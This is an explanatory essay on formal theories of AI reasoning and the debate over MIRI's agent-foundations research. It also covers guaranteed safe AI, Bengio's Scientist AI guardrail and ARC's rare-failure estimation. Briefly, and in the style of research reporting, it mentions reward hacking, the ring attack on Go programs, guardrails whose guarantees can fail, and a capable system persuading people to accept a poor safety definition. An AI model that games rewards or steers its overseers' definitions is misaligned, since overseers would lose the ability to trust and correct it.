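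Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad language because it sees the next entry whatever it predicted. An agent, however, learns about an action only by trying it, so it may forever avoid an action it wrongly expects to be harmful. Leike and Hutter also showed that one standard proof of AIXI's optimality means very little. It proves that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in some, but this is true of every policy. AIXI precisely defines one kind of agent, but nobody has shown that it is the best kind.

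### When others can predict the choice

Expected utility also leaves open what *P*(*o* | *a*) should mean when someone has predicted the action. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time.

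Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The $1 million is either already in the box or not, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the agent should take both. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence of what was predicted. An agent that takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1 million, or $990,000, while one that takes both can expect $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

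Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the same procedure, so its prediction would change with the output, and the agent should take one box.

Evidential and functional decision theory differ if the agent can see inside the box that may hold the million. Suppose the predictor fills that box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about what the box contains. A functional reasoner still takes only the million, because an agent whose decision procedure would take both will rarely find the box full.

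| Theory | Closed box | Transparent box, seen to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Takes both |
| Evidential | Takes one | Takes both |
| Functional | Takes one | Takes one |

Defenders of functional decision theory point out that agents who follow it usually end up with more money. Critics reply that the predictor rewards a foolish disposition, and that anyone who leaves $1,000 in plain sight is choosing badly at that moment. Defenders and critics disagree about whether to judge a single act or the procedure that produces it.

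The problem is more realistic for software than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can find out what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal reasoning leads the agent to betray its copy, because neither can affect the other's choice. But the copies are certain to make the same choice, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

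Functional decision theory handles this case, but nobody has stated the theory fully. To evaluate an option, the agent has to work out what would follow if its procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like working out what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. It is also unclear what counts as an identical copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time. They knew of no satisfactory general method for such cases.

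*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Meulemans and colleagues, extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about others that run similar algorithms, which lets them cooperate in ways that ordinary AIXI-like agents can't. The most general version still starts from Solomonoff's weights, so no computer can run it exactly.

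### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI system may one day design its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the system can't check its replacement by predicting everything it will do. If a chess program could predict every move of a stronger one, it could play those moves itself and wouldn't be weaker. The designer therefore has to reason abstractly, for example by showing that whatever the replacement does will meet some condition.

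Suppose a program controls a reservoir and opens a gate only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that this is safe. It could hand over control to a faster program that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The obvious argument for the handover is that the successor will open a gate only after proving that this is safe, so opening it will be safe. That conclusion assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true.

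Löb's theorem blocks this step. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a sufficiently powerful system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. The reservoir program can therefore trust the successor's proof about a particular gate only if it can prove the gate safe itself, so it gains nothing from the successor's greater ability. If the program instead added a general axiom that everything it can prove is true, Löb's theorem would let it prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and the safety of every gate.

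The program can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each replacement must be weaker than the last. If the first program has five levels of axioms to give up, the sequence ends after five replacements. Researchers at MIRI found partial workarounds in simplified models but no general solution.

Logical induction avoids some of the difficulty by replacing proof with probability. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. If it learns that it will later give a statement a high probability, it raises its present estimate. This trust is weaker than the kind the reservoir program needed. It develops only over time and concerns the accuracy of the reasoner's own later beliefs. It does not cover goals, so a successor with a new design could have accurate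 beliefs and still want to flood the valley.

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In a 2014 paper that Soares and Fallenstein cite, Bárász and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma once. One of them cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. If "both cooperate" were provable, two such programs would each find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Both programs can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem they can then prove that both cooperate. They therefore cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, and a program that always betrays cannot exploit either of them.

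### Worlds too complex for any model

The guarantees for Bayesian prediction assume that the true process is among the hypotheses. Solomonoff met this condition for every computable process by including them all. A real agent can't, because the world contains other agents as complicated as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Instead of one probability distribution, a hypothesis is a set *H* of distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

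the *a* that maximises the minimum, over all *P* in *H*, of EU(*a*).

Suppose a drawbridge always opens on even days, and on odd days a keeper decides for reasons too complicated to model. A ship's captain earns 10 for arriving on an odd day if the bridge opens and loses 5 if it doesn't. Waiting for an even day earns a certain 8. After seeing the bridge open on nine odd days out of ten, a captain who trusted that frequency would expect 8.5 from arriving on an odd day, so she would do that. If the keeper then changed his habits and kept the bridge closed, she would lose 5. An infra-Bayesian captain who knows only the rule for even days considers every way the keeper might behave and waits for the certain 8.

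This resembles the pessimistic predictor that Cohen and colleagues proposed, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. The theory also works for Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor never errs. The set includes both possible predictions. The theory assigns infinite reward to any case in which the prediction is wrong, so the worst case is always one in which it is right. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one.

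In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns, compared with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true partial rule from the start. The results cover a wide class of problems in which nature, or an opponent, can make any choice the rule allows. They don't address how much computation the agent needs. The guarantee is also weak when the rule constrains little. If the captain's hypothesis leaves even days unconstrained too, every voyage has the same worst case and the theory gives her no reason to wait.

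*Value under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2026) connects this idea with AIXI. Some of Solomonoff's programs print a few entries and then stop, so his probabilities for the next 0 and the next 1 add up to less than 1. Some researchers read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it can just as naturally represent complete ignorance about what comes next. They study agents that evaluate the missing probability with methods from imprecise probability theory.

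### What the axioms take from people

None of these theories copies the way people reason, but people chose what to build into them. Solomonoff's programs run on Turing machines, which Alan Turing modelled in 1936 on a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper. The preference for short programs is also an old human principle. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that the method follows both Occam's advice to prefer simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. Sterkenburg shows that the guarantee of convergence requires only Epicurus's advice, because it holds for any weights as long as every computable hypothesis gets a positive one.

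The axioms of expected utility describe how some people think they should choose, but many people break them. In experiments, people often violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing each of two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, should not change which of the two someone prefers. Someone may also be unable to compare a career in music with one in medicine, which violates the axiom that any two options can be compared. Economists proposed worst-case rules in the 1980s partly because people tend to avoid bets with unknown odds and this seemed reasonable. Philosophers test decision theories on puzzles like Newcomb's, largely by whether the answers seem sensible to them.

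People thus use judgement to choose the standard, and the rest follows by proof. These theories still rely much less on human judgement than a system that imitates an expert's steps, because nobody has to approve the billions of programs that Solomonoff's formula weighs. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned without human games, but people had defined what it means to win.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that it isn't clear what would count as a satisfactory theory of uncertainty about mathematics, so they collected 17 properties that seemed desirable to earlier writers or to themselves. No method can have all three of the following properties. A computer can at least approximate the reasoner's beliefs, those beliefs eventually become consistent, and a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true general law, eventually covering all of them, becomes certain of the law. Garrabrant and colleagues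 gave up the third, much as a philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium gives up one judgement to keep others. Someone who cared more about general laws could have given up computability instead, and no theorem determines which choice is right.

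## Whether to develop formal theories of reasoning

No computer can run the best-known formal theories of reasoning, and people have to choose the theories' axioms. In 2017 Daniel Dewey and researchers at MIRI disagreed about whether such theories were still worth developing. MIRI calls this work highly reliable agent design, a name from Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda. A finished theory would describe how an agent that is part of the world should predict, decide and trust its successors, but it would not address efficiency.

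### Why MIRI wanted a theory first

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down MIRI's case. The version he found most convincing has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct some systems once they become capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfactory account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it.
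3. Even minor design mistakes are likely to end in catastrophe.

If all three premises hold, developers should understand good reasoning before they build anything very powerful. Dewey accepted the first and agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic.

MIRI (2015) used an experiment by Bird and Layzell to explain why testing might not catch such mistakes. In 2002, Bird and Layzell had a search program design an electronic oscillator. One of its designs left out the capacitors that human engineers rely on. Instead, its circuit tracks acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would have failed in a room without a computer. Tests in a simulation that ignored radio waves would not have shown that the search could produce such a design.

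In a hypothetical design that depends on 20 early choices, a developer who gets each one right 95 per cent of the time without a theory has only a 36 per cent chance of getting all 20 right. A theory that raised her success rate to 99.5 per cent per choice would raise that chance to 90 per cent, but so would tests that exposed nine in ten of her wrong choices while she could still correct them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether developers will be able to find and fix their mistakes in time.

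Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called Dewey's summary decent but corrected the third premise. He meant that some early choices look small but make the resulting system extremely hard to align with what its operators intend. He didn't expect trivial bugs to cause a catastrophe. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programs that handle the marker carelessly can read or write past the end of the text, which is still a major source of security holes.

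Soares also didn't think that an advanced system had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely be because they couldn't build the system at all, or because they could easily see it was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it. This version of the concern is less dramatic than Dewey's and harder to address with more testing, because a test can reveal a fault without showing how to fix it.

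### Solving a problem in principle

MIRI chose its problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power. With enough computing power, a program like AIXI could learn to answer questions about pictures, but nobody knows how to write the program for the diamond-making agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, however fast the computer.

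Chess shows why MIRI cared about this distinction. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside. He wrote that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move does. The machine was a hoax, as Poe said, but he was wrong to think that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by working through every line of play. No computer could finish that calculation, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, didn't attempt it. But its engineers needed the ideas in Shannon's method, such as the tree of possible moves and a way to search it.

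Soares also compared formal theories of reasoning to the work of Turing and Bayes. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved useful once computers existed. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but probability theory helps engineers see where a learning method will fail. For instance, a system that starts by giving a possibility zero probability can never learn that it is true.

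These examples are all successes, chosen with hindsight. Commenters on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) point out that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that Turing was trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. His work shows that a theory can come before the machines it describes, but it is weaker evidence that researchers can tell in advance which theory engineers will need.

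### Four different benefits

Supporters of this research expect different things from it. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for it in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

| Argument | What the research has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, with or without a precise theory |
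| Precise specification | A theory precise enough to build at least one safe advanced system from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even an opaque neural network |

Wei Dai has made the first argument, which leaves open whether other safety research matters more. The other three arguments each include the claim that aligning advanced AI is hopeless without this work. People at MIRI mostly made the deconfusion argument, and compared building advanced AI today with trying to reach the Moon before anyone invented calculus. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, also expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction argument, although critics seemed to think they did. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does have prediction as a goal.

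A development that weakens one of these arguments can strengthen another. For example, if every advanced system turns out to be a trained network, a blueprint for a different kind of system loses most of its value, but a theory that could predict any agent becomes more useful.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to build on. An imprecise theory can support conclusions one step away, but its errors make anything built on those conclusions unreliable. A safety argument would need at least two steps, from ideal reasoning to what trained networks do, and from there to a safe design. Soares could reply that clearer concepts help developers recognise many kinds of failure even if nobody derives a design from them. That is plausible, but it would make the theories' success hard to measure.

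### Dewey's doubts

Dewey couldn't find a case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's method had been available for years, and his best evidence that they helped was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. He thought the most likely explanation was that the approach isn't promising, though perhaps too few people had tried it.

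A computer can also only approximate such a theory, and the approximation may lose the guarantees that made the theory attractive. Any computable version of Solomonoff's method loses them. A neural network could perhaps be described as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, but Dewey doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and search through possible actions. He pointed to Bayesian methods as a better example of useful theory. This is a fair defence of theory in general, but it doesn't give the example Dewey asked for, in which a complete account of reasoning helped with a real system.

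Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. In 2016 twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, assessed recent MIRI papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called the result a very valuable record. Dewey concluded from the reviews that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual style might explain some of the lack of support, but the reviewers had generally understood the papers. A few found some of the work impressive. Dewey admitted that experts can overlook good work. He was fairly sure, for example, that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up.

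He gave a mature version of the research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers build safe systems, assuming little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for the alternatives, above all training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He also expected that if the lack of a theory did put developers at risk, some informative failures would come early enough to show that they needed one.

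These percentages are Dewey's personal judgements, and he said that some of his views would probably prove mistaken. He still wanted to support some of this work because few others were likely to fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked in 2018 whether rationality has a simple theory. Physicists can define an object's momentum in a short equation, as its mass times its velocity. Biologists can't do the same for an organism's evolutionary fitness, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that reasoning is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality". He rejected it, partly because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks looks messy.

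Demski answered that MIRI's research hardly depends on this view. He thought rationality was closer to fitness, but biologists still need that concept to explain why animals are as they are. Ngo then objected only to MIRI's method of starting from ideal reasoners and working down towards real ones. He argued that an ideal can be incoherent, as "perfect fitness" seems to be. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction describes a reasoner that has limited computing power and keeps improving.

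Engineers can use the physics of a frictionless slope because real slopes behave more like it as they get smoother. Nobody has shown that AI systems behave more like MIRI's ideal reasoners as they become more capable, though there is some loose evidence of this for Solomonoff's ideal. Cole Wyeth, who has also worked on AIXI, predicted that language models would do reasonably well on sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without any special training. In a comment on Altair's post, he reports that an experiment apparently confirmed this.

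Another commenter there argues that the field should run many more such tests, because humans and language models are both available for experiments and a theory that doesn't apply to either is unlikely to fit the first very powerful systems. Altair replies that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, but after more than three years he doesn't have one to test. His answer is candid, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the work is progressing slowly or not at all.

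In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held a view very close to the one he had criticised. He now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His reversal shows that the question is still open among people who know the work well, but he cited no new result that would settle it.

### A theory that helps the wrong people, or is wrong

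A successful theory could do harm by making AI systems more capable. If it helped with capability more than with safety, developers would have less time to solve the safety problems. Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. Wyeth's comment includes a small example of how theory could improve capability, Peter Bloem's finding that training a network first on a task resembling Solomonoff's made it better at predicting text. MIRI preferred problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, but other developers could still use the solutions.

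The opposite danger is that developers build a mistaken theory into a system that follows it exactly. For example, a program might spend a city's emergency budget to maximise the expected number of lives saved. It could fund an ambulance station that is certain to save 100 people. A stranger then offers to save a trillion future people in exchange for the money, and the program estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth. His offer is worth 1,000 expected lives, so the program gives him the money instead of funding the station.

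A human official would fund the ambulances, even if she couldn't say where the calculation went wrong. The designers could prevent this particular mistake by limiting how much any outcome can count, but only if they thought of the problem beforehand. Dewey considered it an advantage of learning from people that researchers don't have to notice every critical problem before they build the system.

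The objection applies mainly to precise specification. Someone who wants only clearer concepts doesn't have to allocate the budget by formula, and can use the example of the stranger to learn where the formula fails.

### What happened after 2017

Developers built today's leading systems without a formal theory of reasoning, by training networks whose procedures nobody specified. Dewey's doubts about whether such a theory would apply have therefore held up so far. Developers have also moved away from his preferred alternative, increasingly rewarding results instead of training systems to reason in approved steps.

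Informative failures came early, as Dewey expected, including reward hacking and the ring attack on superhuman Go programs. Developers mostly responded by changing the training, which didn't make the Go programs secure against the attack. This resembles Soares's prediction of a fault that everyone can see and nobody knows how to fix, but it doesn't show that a formal theory would have helped.

MIRI itself later moved away from this research. According to MIRI, it made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and shifted its primary effort between 2017 and 2020 to projects that needed more engineering. It then gave priority to policy and communications, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction (MIRI, 2024). It had also become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development (MIRI, *April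 2024 Newsletter*, 2024).

Later that year MIRI eliminated its Agent Foundations team, as Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. In the comments on MIRI's (2024) June newsletter, someone from MIRI explained that its leaders no longer had enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, though the commenter thought the research did more good than harm. An employee commenting on MIRI's (2025) fundraiser still thought the team had clearly been worthwhile at the time, because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

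This outcome supports Dewey's doubt that the theory would be ready for early advanced systems. It is much weaker evidence that researchers couldn't find such a theory with more time, because MIRI had lost hope in alignment research generally, and a project that needs 40 years will look like a failure after ten.

Some of the researchers have since regrouped. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces that he, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and two others will continue the work at Resolution, an organisation focused on automating alignment research. Their projects concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it.

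### Proofs about what a system does

Other researchers want mathematical assurance without first explaining how an ideal agent reasons. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed one approach, called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system's actions will meet the specification in the model.

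For example, a reservoir overflows at 100 centimetres. The model assumes that the water rises by at most 2 centimetres an hour, and that the gate takes an hour to open and then lowers the level. A simple program reads the level every hour and opens the gate whenever it is 90 or more. When the program starts to open the gate, the previous reading was below 90, so the level is below 92 and stays below 94 while the gate opens. The reservoir therefore never overflows in the model.

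The proof holds however the rest of the control system reasons, so an opaque network could manage the reservoir as long as the simple program could override it. But the proof covers only what is in the model, which leaves out events such as a landslide that raises the water by a metre in a minute. And nobody can write an equally exact model of how a city's residents will respond to a new law.

Software is an easier case because developers can specify much of a program's behaviour exactly. In a 2025 paper, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues tested whether language models could write programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean, a language mathematicians use for proofs. A program proven to meet its specification can still do the wrong thing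 if the specification omits something important.

### A cautious predictor

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. It would consider many theories that might explain its data, weigh them by Bayes' rule and answer questions with probabilities. Bengio set out the plan in 2025 and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the chance of harm is too high.

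An average over all the theories could miss a danger, because the true theory may still have little weight. Bengio and colleagues have therefore studied guardrails that use the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. They rely on a known property of Bayes' rule. If the true theory starts with weight *w*, then for any *δ* between 0 and 1,

the chance that its weight ever falls below *δ* × *w* is at most *δ*.

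If *w* is one in 1,000 and *δ* is 1 per cent, the guardrail can ignore every theory whose weight is below one in 100,000. It then has at least a 99 per cent chance of never discarding the true one. As long as the true theory remains, the guardrail's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the true risk.

This makes the guardrail very cautious, since a far-fetched theory with a weight of one in 50,000 could block a useful action. The guarantee also fails if none of the theories is true, which is the problem infra-Bayesianism tries to address. A real system would also have to estimate the weights with a neural network, and the guarantee doesn't cover the network's errors.

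### Estimates where proof is too hard

Testing can't rule out very rare failures. If a system passes a million independent tests, its failure rate could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Proving anything useful about a large network is usually too hard. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, is looking for a method between testing and proof, which it calls heuristic arguments.

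A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason not to. If two alarms each fail on one day in 1,000, the first estimate is that both fail on one day in a million. If an engineer then discovers that they share a battery, which dies on one day in 10,000, the estimate rises to about one in 10,000. The centre hopes to estimate the probability of a network's rare failures in a similar way, by following the network's internal calculations.

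In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton presented a comparison of methods for estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from a model's internal values was more accurate than random testing, but searching for inputs that produced the output and then correcting the estimate for the search worked best. In early 2026 the centre released a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 adjustable values each, as a challenge to researchers trying to explain how networks work. Commercial language models have billions of such values, so this research is a long way from assuring the safety of a leading system.

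Heuristic arguments are closer to Rice and Manheim's prediction argument than most of MIRI's theories are, because they start from the network that developers actually built. They are also less ambitious because they estimate the behaviour of one known network at a time and don't need a general theory of agents.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems that can do mathematics could make all this research take less work. Proofs are especially safe to delegate to them, because a small program can check a formal proof no matter who or what produced it, so people can use a superhuman mathematician's proofs without having to trust it. Gillen says his team joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, though he isn't sure how much this will help.

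Finding proofs may be a small part of the work. Altair says that his field is still working out which mathematical objects to study. If a researcher spends 80 per cent of her time choosing definitions and 20 per cent proving theorems, instant proofs would make her only 1.25 times as fast. They also wouldn't correct a bad definition. A checker can confirm that the reservoir never overflows in the model even if the model leaves out landslides.

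MIRI anticipated part of this difficulty in 2015. It looked for problems that people would have to solve before they could safely delegate them, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. Choosing what "safe" or "rational" should mean is one such problem. No program can check the choice, and a capable system might persuade people to accept a poor definition.

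AI mathematicians could still help people choose a definition by quickly working out what each one implies. One might show within an hour that a proposed rule for emergency budgets would require paying the stranger, and the designers could reject the rule before anyone used it. This would work less well where people disagree about whether a consequence is absurd. Companies that want more capable systems can use the same AI mathematicians, so faster proofs won't necessarily put safety researchers ahead of them.
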